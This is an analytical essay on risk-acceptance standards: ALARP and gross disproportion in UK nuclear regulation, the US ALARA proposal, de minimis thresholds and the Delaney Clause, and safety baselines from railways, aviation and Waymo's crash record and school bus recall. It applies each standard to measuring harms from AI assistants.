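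HSE has no formula for deciding when the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what should count as gross. HSE's nuclear inspectors started from the ratios of cost to benefit that HSE had given to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

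### The dispute over "gross disproportion"

*ALARP—What does it really mean?* examines an apparent conflict between ALARP and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ordinary analysis, a safety measure is justified only if it costs no more than its benefit is worth, which is £9,300 in the example. The gross disproportion test could require spending ten times as much.

The economic objection is that the other £84,000 might prevent more harm elsewhere. But the employer keeps any money it saves while someone else bears the risk, so it seems reasonable to make the employer spend more than the safety benefit is worth. This margin also protects people when the employer has underestimated the danger. That second argument is weaker if the analysts have already chosen cautious figures, as HSE says they generally do for major hazards, because the calculation then allows for the same uncertainty twice.

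The legal basis for the gross disproportion test is also uncertain. In *Baker*, Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". He thought the law only required an employer to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, some people regard this comment as binding and others don't.

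The Taskforce also found that ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet in the nuclear industry. When one plant adds a precaution, inspectors and companies start treating it as good practice, so the next plant has to match it even if the risk hasn't changed. Companies often give in because adding a precaution is easier than arguing with the regulator. When the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) challenged the position of the spent fuel pool in one proven reactor design, one suggested alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after an argument that took a lot of time and money.

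The Taskforce's main example was a target for public exposure to radiation. ONR started from HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million per year. It then applied the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation carries a risk of cancer in proportion to its size, however small the dose. The model puts the risk of fatal cancer at 5% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose, so:

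0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts (mSv), per year

A single transatlantic flight gives a passenger about four times ONR's figure of 0.02 mSv, and the legal limit for the public is 50 times that figure, at 1 mSv a year. ONR's defenders reply that inspectors use the figure only to decide when to stop asking for improvements. The Taskforce answers that companies and inspectors treat it as a goal in practice, partly because ONR calls it an "objective" that reflects modern standards.

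### What the government promised, and what has happened

The Taskforce wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with a plain proportionality test. Employers would weigh the hazard, its likelihood and the number of people it could hurt against the cost and difficulty of a precaution, and consider whether the precaution might stop a desirable activity altogether. The Taskforce also wanted regulators to treat broadly acceptable risks as already ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to.

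In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the UK government took a more cautious line on the legal test. It said it would keep the term "grossly disproportionate" and define it in legislation to help employers in the nuclear industry. It promised to consult by the summer and aimed to finalise any changes by the end of the year. An expert panel would report by June on what "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" should mean for nuclear sites. The government ruled out changing HSE's framework, the legal dose limits or the linear model.

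It called the 0.02 mSv target overly conservative because the average person in the UK receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, 130 times as much. This comparison shows that the average dose is common, but not that it is harmless. Nearly all of it comes from natural radiation and medical procedures, and under the linear model each year's dose carries a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 7,700. The government also says that the target leads to safety upgrades with no health benefits, but under the linear model, which it has decided to keep, the benefits are tiny rather than zero. The Taskforce's argument about cost is stronger, because very small benefits may not justify the cost of redesigning a reactor.

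Progress since March has been slow. A review by the Centre for British Progress, reported by Wangmo (2026) in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, found significant headway on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations. At the end of September, the clarification of the risk definitions was more than 90 days overdue.

The regulators have moved faster on their own guidance. ONR has published a policy to remind its inspectors that good practice informs their judgement but is not itself a legal requirement. It also consulted on its main safety principles from July to September and expected to publish the final version in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). In September, ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers that their work so far included new guidance on safety documents, better coordination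 and changes of management (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). None of these steps defines gross disproportion. In late November, the government was still aiming to complete the whole programme by the end of 2027 (Bradstock, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, 2026).

### The American proposal to drop a similar rule

The United States has a similar rule to ALARP for radiation, called ALARA, or "as low as reasonably achievable". Nuclear companies have to stay within the dose limits and also reduce doses further where they reasonably can. On 1 July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) proposed to remove this second duty, which is about 50 years old, and keep the existing dose limits for workers and the public.

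The NRC argues that ALARA is too subjective and leads to overcautious assessments and inconsistent enforcement. It would replace ALARA with a "graded approach" that uses fixed thresholds to determine how companies must manage doses below the limits. It also wants to let some workers exceed certain annual limits if their dose over several years stays within bounds. The agency estimates that the changes would save the industry about $9.53 million a year in total, a modest sum for a national industry, though it says it couldn't quantify every effect.

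Some radiation specialists support the change. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called ALARA "a fair idea" but said that it had pushed companies into ever stricter measures and that people disagree about what is reasonable (Brumfiel, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026). NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that the agency was making its rules clearer without lowering the safety standard (Nuclear News, *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, 2026). The NRC expects companies that already follow the present rules to comply with the new ones without changing anything.

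The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, made a broader complaint in November about a "double standard". It said governments regulate even the smallest planned radiation dose from human activity but don't control doses from food, the environment or flights (World Nuclear News, *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry*, 2026).

*US looking at easing restrictions on radiation exposure* (Dobkin, 2026) quotes a warning that the change would add to disease when cancer rates are already rising among younger people. In Beyond Nuclear International's *Reframing radiation exposure as a "benefit"* (2026), the campaigner Cindy Folkers points out that the NRC's draft analysis lists increased exposure of workers and the public as a benefit of the rule, and argues that the rule would let plants release more radioactive material. According to ASNT (2026), a professional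 society for industrial testing, NRC official David Garmon said that a disputed figure of 25 millirem (0.25 mSv) was only a threshold for reporting releases, and that plants would still have to record and monitor them down to zero.

The NRC refused requests for more time to comment and closed the consultation on 31 August. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November.

The critics' best argument rests on the linear no-threshold model, under which any reduction in dose prevents some cancer. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes that the NRC's draft keeps this model. If the model is right, a cheap reduction below the limit is still worth making, and removing ALARA takes away a general duty to make it. But supporters of the removal are right that "reasonable" doesn't specify when a company may stop reducing doses. The Taskforce made much the same complaint about ALARP in Britain, which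 suggests that a duty to keep improving works better when regulators also say where they will stop asking for more.

### What ALARP takes for granted

ALARP requires a duty holder, meaning someone who controls the risk and has to justify leaving it in place. In a coal mine, that was the owner. With an AI assistant, one company may train the model, another may build it into an app, and an employer may tell its staff to use the app, so each controls only some of the precautions. The Taskforce found a similar problem at defence and decommissioning sites, where one organisation can increase another's risk by trying to reduce its own, and nobody has to consider the total.

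Good practice decides most cases, so ALARP works best in industries that have had time to agree on what good practice is. Much of this agreement is missing for AI assistants. Even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI didn't always agree on what a good reply to someone in distress looks like.

The calculation also requires someone to count the harm and put a value on it. HSE could put a monetary value on the explosion because it had a probability, a number of deaths and a value for each death. Nobody has a reliable number of deaths caused by AI assistants, and there is no standard value for a delusion encouraged by one. A company can still compare a cheap safeguard with an obvious danger, as in HSE's example of the bruised knees, but it can't yet do the full calculation for most everyday failures.

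HSE applies the ordinary duty to AI at work, so an employer must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* directs inspectors to the detailed ALARP documents when the work is unusual and good practice doesn't exist yet, as is the case for many uses of AI assistants. For example, a factory that uses an assistant to write instructions for handling solvents must assess the risk before anyone follows them. When someone asks the same assistant about chest pain at home, no employer has to assess the risk.

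## When is a risk small enough to ignore?

British inspectors normally stop asking for improvements once a person's yearly risk of death is below about one in a million. American food and chemical regulators also use one in a million as a threshold, but they apply it to a different risk and took it from a different source. Lawyers call a risk this small *de minimis*, from a Latin maxim meaning "the law does not concern itself with trifles".

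Many AI assistant failures are rare, but whether they are rare enough to dismiss as de minimis depends on what the company counts. The chance of a failure can be well below a threshold for a single message and far above it for a whole year, because the assistant handles so many messages in that time.

### From a legal maxim to a number

Whipple's *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* gives the example of a police officer who doesn't bother to fine a driver for going one mile per hour over the limit. A regulator can similarly decide that the risk from a chemical is too small to need a rule.

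In 1958 the US Congress did the opposite for additives that cause cancer. Under the Delaney Clause, no food additive could count as safe if it was "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", however little of it people would eat and however useful it was. Congressman James Delaney was reacting to a decision by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to allow small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Scientists had told Congress that nobody could work out a safe dose of a carcinogen, so banning all of them seemed the only safe option. Congress extended the ban to colourings in 1960 and to animal drugs in 1968.

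Congress also made an exception for drugs given to farm animals. Farmers could use a carcinogenic drug if it left "no residue" in the food, which in practice meant none that a laboratory could detect. Joseph Rodricks, who worked at the FDA at the time, recalls in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019) that a powerful carcinogen could be legal at a higher level than a weak one simply because it was harder to detect. The FDA had a similar difficulty with aflatoxin, a carcinogen made by mould on peanuts. It had tied its limit to what chemists could detect and tightened it by a third as their methods improved. By 1972 they could detect a tenth of the new limit, and lowering the limit to match would have meant throwing away a large part of the peanut crop.

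The alternative was to choose a risk and work out which dose would produce it. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traced the choice back to a food scare. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, the government found traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller in cranberries and asked the National Cancer Institute which doses of such substances were safe. Two of the institute's scientists, Nathan Mantel and William Bryan, published a method for answering this in 1961. The method needed a definition of "safe", so they assumed a 1 in 100 million chance of developing cancer. When asked where the number came from, Mantel said, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

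The FDA proposed the same number for animal drug residues in 1973, but its final rule in 1977 used one in a million. It had asked for comments on the threshold but received only two comments on the whole proposal. Rodricks, who advised on the rule, says choosing the number was a matter of policy, not science.

Kelly, a toxicology consultant, asked officials at many agencies where their one-in-a-million risk threshold came from, and none of them knew. One told her, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." She concluded that the number was arbitrary and had no sound scientific, social or economic basis.

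She is right about the origin of the one-in-a-million threshold, but an arbitrary number can still be sensible, as many speed limits are. Shrader-Frechette (2024) argues that later research by Finkel and Johnson, who asked people about the size of risks, supports one in a million as a de minimis level. This is some evidence that the FDA chose well, though the agency didn't have it at the time.

Kelly's objection to how regulators later used the number is harder to answer. The FDA meant it as a screening level, below which the agency wouldn't look further, and said the number did not define an acceptable risk. Other officials then treated it as the highest risk anyone should have to accept. Kelly compares this to deciding that a car moving at less than one mile per hour is practically stationary, and then making one mile per hour the speed limit on motorways. But some American regulators were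 much more lenient. Under the 1990 rules for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, risks from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 were generally acceptable, and a review of 132 federal decisions put the level regulators accepted in practice at about 1 in 10,000.

### What one in a million measures

In toxicology, one in a million is the extra chance of developing cancer from a lifetime of exposure, usually taken to be 70 years. HSE's figure is the chance of dying in a single year. Someone who faced HSE's yearly risk for 70 years would have a total risk of about:

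70 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 14,000

Two regulators that both use "one in a million" can have thresholds that differ by a factor of 70. That factor doesn't include the difference between counting cancers, as one regulator does, and counting deaths, as the other does.

The toxicologists' number is also an upper-bound estimate, so the true risk is probably lower. Animal experiments can't measure a risk near one in a million. They usually detect only lifetime tumour risks of about one in ten or more, so researchers give the animals high doses and use a mathematical model to estimate the risk at low doses. In the 1970s, several models fitted the experiments equally well but gave very different estimates for low doses. The FDA chose a straight line down to zero because it was unlikely to underestimate the risk.

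Suppose that 10 milligrams a day of some chemical gives one extra animal in ten a tumour. (This ignores the differences between animals and people.) On a straight line, the dose with a one in a million risk is 100,000 times smaller:

10 mg × (0.000001 ÷ 0.1) = 0.0001 mg a day

Estimates of AI failures aren't usually cautious in this way. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, thought their counts of actual harm were probably too low. A company that uses the toxicologists' threshold but compares it with an underestimate of harm gives its users less protection than the threshold is meant to provide.

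### How courts treated trivial risks

The US Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision required the workplace safety agency to find a significant risk before tightening an exposure limit. The history of the disputed benzene limit shows why such a finding was useful. Government health researchers had first recommended one part per million for vinyl chloride, a different chemical, because it was about the lowest level that simple instruments could detect. They then recommended the same limit for benzene, partly because a lower one might have required employers to remove benzene that is normally present in the air. Neither reason concerned how many workers would get leukaemia. According to Rodricks, the decision did much to make risk assessment a permanent part of American regulation.

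The Delaney Clause raised the opposite question of whether an agency could ignore a tiny risk when Congress had told it to act. In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes that cause cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel had put the lifetime risk to people at no more than 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19 and 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. The FDA called the risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk".

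The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the challenge in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) and agreed that the risks were trivial. The judges noted that a person runs a one in a million lifetime risk of cancer by eating one peanut with the permitted amount of aflatoxin every 250 days, or by spending 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger, instead of in Washington. But they ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because Congress had left no exception for small risks.

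The judges could see why Congress might have wanted such a strict rule. Cancer frightened the public, some legislators thought that colourings had no real value, and Congress could change the law if it proved a mistake. The judges also saw how the rule could make people less safe. Because it covered only cancer, a manufacturer that couldn't use a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer might switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of poisoning people in some other way.

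A common argument for ignoring trivial risks is that it saves officials time. The judges found that it saved none here, because the FDA could call the dyes' risk trivial only after animal tests and a full risk assessment. An AI company would have the same problem with any failure it hadn't yet measured.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a similar argument for four carcinogenic pesticides and lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The law allowed pesticide residues in processed food up to the level permitted in the raw crop, and applied the Delaney Clause only above that level. The EPA complained that this rule could ban a pesticide that became concentrated during processing while allowing a more dangerous one that didn't. The judges replied that only Congress could fix this.

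Congress changed the rule for pesticide residues in 1996, and the House of Representatives voted for the change by 417 to 0. *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998) explains that the new law took these residues out of the Delaney Clause and required "a reasonable certainty of no harm" instead. An accompanying report interpreted this as no more than one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime, and the law added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children. The clause still covers other food additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval for the use of Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats, in food and swallowed medicines.

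A zero-risk rule does the least damage when people can easily do without the thing it bans. People could easily do without a shade of lipstick, but it would be harder to do without an assistant that answers questions about medicines. A law banning any assistant that had ever given a wrong dose would leave no assistants. A ban makes more sense for a feature that few would miss, such as an agent's ability to delete files permanently without asking.

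### Does a natural background justify adding more?

Another way to set a threshold is to compare a new risk with one that people already face. In *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg argues that natural radiation can't be very harmful because humanity has survived it throughout its history. He concludes that a much smaller artificial dose shouldn't worry anyone. A colleague of his suggested a threshold of about 20 millirem (0.2 millisieverts, or mSv) a year, which is roughly how much the natural dose varies. Weinberg admits that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but thinks the arguments would never end without one.

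In November 2026, the World Nuclear Association complained of a "double standard" for planned and everyday radiation. According to World Nuclear News, the association wants regulators to set a cutoff below which they take no further action. It points out that two return flights between London and New York give a passenger about the same dose as an average year's work at a nuclear power station. It also says that clear evidence of harm exists only above about 100 mSv, and that the average person worldwide receives about 3 mSv a year from natural sources.

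The survival of the species is weak evidence that a dose is harmless, because a population can survive a hazard that kills a few of its members every year. Under the linear no-threshold model, which the association accepts as the best current basis for radiation protection, Weinberg's 0.2 mSv would carry a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of fatal cancer, ten times HSE's broadly acceptable level. The association replies that the model is unreliable at such low doses. That may be true, but this argument is about how harmful the radiation is and doesn't depend on the existence of natural radiation.

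The same goes for the association's complaint that strict rules force companies to treat recyclable material as radioactive waste, at considerable expense. If so, regulators may be spending too much to prevent too little harm, but the reason is the cost of the precaution, not the existence of cosmic rays. Treating all doses alike could also mean doing more about natural radiation, such as radon, a gas that gives the average person in Britain 1.3 mSv a year.

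When Congress debated the Delaney Clause for colourings in 1960, Arthur Flemming, the US health secretary, used natural hazards to argue the opposite. He said that because people were already exposed to some carcinogens by accident, it was "all the more imperative" not to add others deliberately. He was right that a harm that happens anyway doesn't by itself justify causing more of it, though his argument goes too far if it means that the benefits of an addition can never justify its risk.

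In the late 1970s, farmers were using DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to make cattle grow faster. A cancer researcher testified to the FDA that the traces in meat added almost nothing to the oestrogen that people and cattle produce naturally, and that DES acted in the same way. The agency found evidence that DES had properties of its own, and estimated that the detectable traces carried a risk well above the level it considered negligible. It banned this use of DES in 1979. The natural background level would have been a poor guide, because the comparison assumed that natural oestrogen and DES were equally harmful.

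A large background can also hide real harm. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, repeat an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point. Among 1,000 people exposed to each one:

| Substance | Deaths without it | Deaths with it | What investigators can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 0 | 5 | Who the victims were |
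| B | 10 | 15 | That about 5 people died from it, but not which ones |
| C | 100 | 105 | Nothing, because chance could explain the difference |

Each substance kills five people, so it would be strange to ignore only substance C. AI assistants may often resemble substance C. So many people have suicidal thoughts for other reasons that a small number of deaths caused by bad replies might never show up in national statistics, though they would be just as serious as deaths that are easier to detect.

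### Cutting a risk into pieces

A more basic objection from philosophers is that anyone can get a risk below a de minimis threshold by dividing it up. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines a house with a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, split evenly between two types that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance. If people may ignore any risk below 1 in 15,000, they can ignore each type separately but not the combined risk, although nothing about the house has changed.

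Lundgren and Stefánsson apply the same reasoning to populations. Suppose a chemical gives each of five million people a one in a million chance of dying. A town of 10,000 people has only about a 1% chance of a single death, so every town might call the risk trivial. For the whole country, the chance of at least one death is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000 ≈ 99.3%

About five people will probably die. A regulator who assessed each town separately would have ignored an almost certain death, which no one would consider a trifling risk.

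Making the threshold less precise doesn't help. The philosopher Martin Peterson rejected thresholds based on a specific number, on what science can detect, or on natural levels. He argued that the real limit is vague, and that this explains why experts disagree about whether a one-in-a-million risk is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague limit has to depend on how many people face the risk. Someone then has to choose whether to count people in the town or the whole country, and that choice can determine whether the risk is considered negligible.

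Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation, rather than ones that are merely improbable. Dividing asbestos into types doesn't make finding it more abnormal, so the risk can no longer be dismissed by dividing it. But Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, point out that an extremely high level of radon is both more abnormal and more dangerous than an ordinary one. Smith's rule would also be a poor fit for AI assistants, because it could mean ignoring a bizarre reply that nobody can explain, however much damage it did.

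Dividing a risk into small pieces matters less when there are only a few of them. The D.C. Circuit calculated that someone would have to be exposed to more than 2,000 chemicals, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, to reach even a hundredth of the risk from smoking. But a person who uses an AI assistant daily can easily send more than 2,000 messages a year.

Suppose that one message in 10 million leads to an injury, that a conversation contains 10 messages, and that someone has 1,000 conversations a year. (These numbers are invented, and assume that every message carries the same risk.)

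| What the company counts | Chance of injury | Compared with one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 1 in 10 million | 10 times lower |
| One conversation | 1 in a million | The same |
| One person's use over a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times higher |
| One person's use over 70 years | About 1 in 15 | About 68,000 times higher |

All four rows describe the same assistant. With a billion users like this one, it would injure about a million people a year, even though the risk per message is a tenth of the supposedly negligible level.

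A company could also count wrong doses separately for paracetamol, ibuprofen and several hundred other medicines, or start a new count whenever it released a new model. Each count might look trivial even if the same fault caused all the injuries.

### Why people still need a cutoff

The best defence of de minimis thresholds is that nobody has time to consider every risk. Whipple notes that an agency may have a legal duty to regulate a whole class of substances but too few staff to examine them all. A threshold lets the agency concentrate on the worst ones and lets companies know when to expect regulation. In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), Adler argues that this is the only possible justification. Policymakers with unlimited time and perfect reasoning would not need a cutoff. Real policymakers have neither, so some cutoffs are probably justified, but Adler says it isn't clear which ones.

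Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that cutoffs save effort. To use one properly, a regulator would have to add up the risk over the whole population, now and in the future, and allow for other risks that might be added later. That is at least as hard as the analysis the cutoff was supposed to avoid. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), they answer Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as useful for handling risk in practice.

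This criticism is convincing against a cutoff that declares small risks harmless, but much less so against one that only decides what to look at first. An AI company can't have people investigate every odd reply among 100 million conversations a day, so it has to set most of them aside, and a rough rule for choosing which ones is better than none. It can still reopen the question when similar reports accumulate, as long as it hasn't discarded the earlier ones as harmless.

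Easy improvements are also worth making when a risk is low priority. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine two playground paints that are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer. Anyone choosing between them should obviously take the safer one, but counting a tiny risk as zero would make them equally good. Similarly, a company should correct even a rare wrong dose if it can do so at almost no cost. British employers already have to reduce risks when doing so is this easy.

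Some versions of the de minimis principle set the threshold by probability alone, while others use probability multiplied by the severity of the harm. The second approach suits AI assistants better, because a limit of one in a million messages would be far too strict for wrong film dates but could be far too lax for fatal advice.

For serious failures, the most informative measure is usually the yearly risk to a person who uses the assistant for the relevant purpose. For wrong doses, this is the yearly risk to a person who asks about medicines, added up across all medicines, apps and model versions. Engineers can still use the rate per conversation to check whether a new model is better than the old one.

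Some of the failures that researchers have measured are too common to be de minimis, even by the lower estimates. Sharma and colleagues found that users seemed to take on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, or 480 in a million. Many of those beliefs may have done little damage, so this is not a rate of serious harm. But the cases are common enough that a company could dismiss them only by arguing that the harm was minor.

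## Must an AI assistant be safer than what people would use instead?

Transport regulators often ask whether a new vehicle or railway is at least as safe as what people already use. They then don't have to justify a numerical limit such as one in a million, but they must agree on what to compare it with. For a new metro line, the obvious comparison is an existing one. An AI assistant could replace a search engine, a doctor, a friend or no help at all, and it may be safer than one of these and more dangerous than another.

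### Railways, aircraft and careful drivers

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes several national methods for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including Britain's ALARP and France's GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"). Under GAMAB, a new railway must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent one already in service, so each safer railway raises the minimum for the next.

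The word "globally" allows trade-offs. A driverless metro could trap more passengers in its doors than the old trains did, as long as it made up for this with fewer collisions.

The standard also includes a German method called minimum endogenous mortality, which compares the railway with the risk of death that people already face. It starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, children aged 5 to 15, and puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 per year. It then assumes that a person may be exposed to about 20 technical systems, so each one may add no more than a twentieth:

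0.0002 ÷ 20 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year

This limit works reasonably well for a railway with a million passengers, where it would allow up to ten deaths a year, but it would allow up to 10,000 for an AI assistant with a billion users. The baseline is also out of date, since fewer than 1 in 10,000 children of these ages now die each year in much of Western Europe. Updating it would more than halve the limit.

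Aviation's best-known limit looks like an absolute number. As Ziosi and colleagues note, American rules say that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not happen more than once in a billion flight hours. But this number also began as a comparison. In the past, aircraft had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their technical systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, and assumed that each had about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic:

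1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The figure of 100 was a guess, but the regulators started with the total risk and then divided it, so a manufacturer can't make a dangerous aircraft look safe by splitting its faults into smaller categories. Dividing the total risk is hard for an AI assistant because nobody can list all the ways a conversation might go wrong when it can be about anything.

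Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The first aim is demanding because careful and competent drivers are safer than the average, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

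The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the system depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the safety principles should contain. It also brought forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026, and said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

### Waymo's cars and human drivers

The best evidence on whether a machine drives more safely than people comes from Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas without a human driver. Waymo publishes their crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same places:

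| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo's cars had about three.

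Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, using the reports it must send to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The crash rates for human drivers come from police reports. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes than quiet suburbs.

It also adjusts the injury rate for human drivers upward, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment is open to question, since the 32% is a national estimate and the true share varies from place to place. But without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

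The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and trivial bumps, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) put Waymo's rate of these crashes 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same as in its own figures.

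Waymo's results varied widely between cities. Its rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. IIHS could study only Waymo because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS also said that the federal reporting system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The results therefore don't show how the cars would do on a country lane or in heavy snow. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

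Waymo's baseline is also easier to beat than the British one, because it includes every driver on the road. That baseline is right for estimating how the cars affect the number of injuries, but beating it doesn't show that they match a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers alone, since nobody records how many miles they drive. A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this problem. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent car models, so a stricter baseline made little difference in that study.

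### The school bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict other vehicles' movements. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the change interfered with an older feature for keeping the cars out of the way of buses. A car would stop for a school bus, the software would calculate that the car was blocking the bus, and the car would drive on while the lights were still flashing.

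According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company corrected the software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. A week after the update, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had taken its cars off the road at those times or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo decided not to suspend its service.

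On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles because Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses. It did so after considering how often human drivers do the same, and even though no Waymo car had hit anyone while doing it. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the announcement, in which Waymo said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards meant recognising when their behaviour should be better.

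The problem continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

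In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said that every car had the new software (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Opening an inquiry does not mean the correction failed, and Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

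Waymo's better crash rate didn't excuse this failure. It couldn't have revealed the failure either, because none of the incidents led to a crash. The rate would have been just as good if Waymo's cars had ignored every school bus in Texas without crashing.

The recall is a fairly easy test of the principle, though, because Waymo had already installed the new software when it announced the recall and so suffered little beyond embarrassment. Two later recalls are better evidence. In one, cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, and in the other they could enter closed construction zones on motorways. Waymo had no permanent fix for either fault at first. NHTSA records that the company tightened the weather limits on its service because of the flooding problem and restricted motorway driving because of the construction zones. Both measures meant turning away some passengers whom its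 cars would, on average, probably have carried more safely than a human driver.

Waymo kept its cars in service throughout, even during school hours in Austin, which would be hard to defend if they injured more people than human drivers do. The comparison with human drivers therefore helps decide whether the cars should be on the road at all, but leaving a known fault in place needs its own justification, which depends on how dangerous the fault is and how hard it would be to correct. Likewise, an AI company could be justified in offering medical advice because its assistant does better than a web search, but not in leaving in a mistake about insulin that it could correct in a week.

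### What would people use instead of an assistant?

Waymo's passengers would presumably have travelled in a car with a human driver otherwise, but the alternatives to an AI assistant vary. Someone with a rash, for example, might have searched the web, rung a doctor, asked a sister or waited to see if it went away.

A professional is the strictest of these baselines. It makes sense when the assistant takes the professional's place, for example when a company advertises it as a substitute for a lawyer or when a user cancels an appointment because the assistant reassured them. It makes less sense for someone who needs help at three in the morning and can't afford a doctor. If regulators banned every assistant that was worse than a good doctor, that person would get no help.

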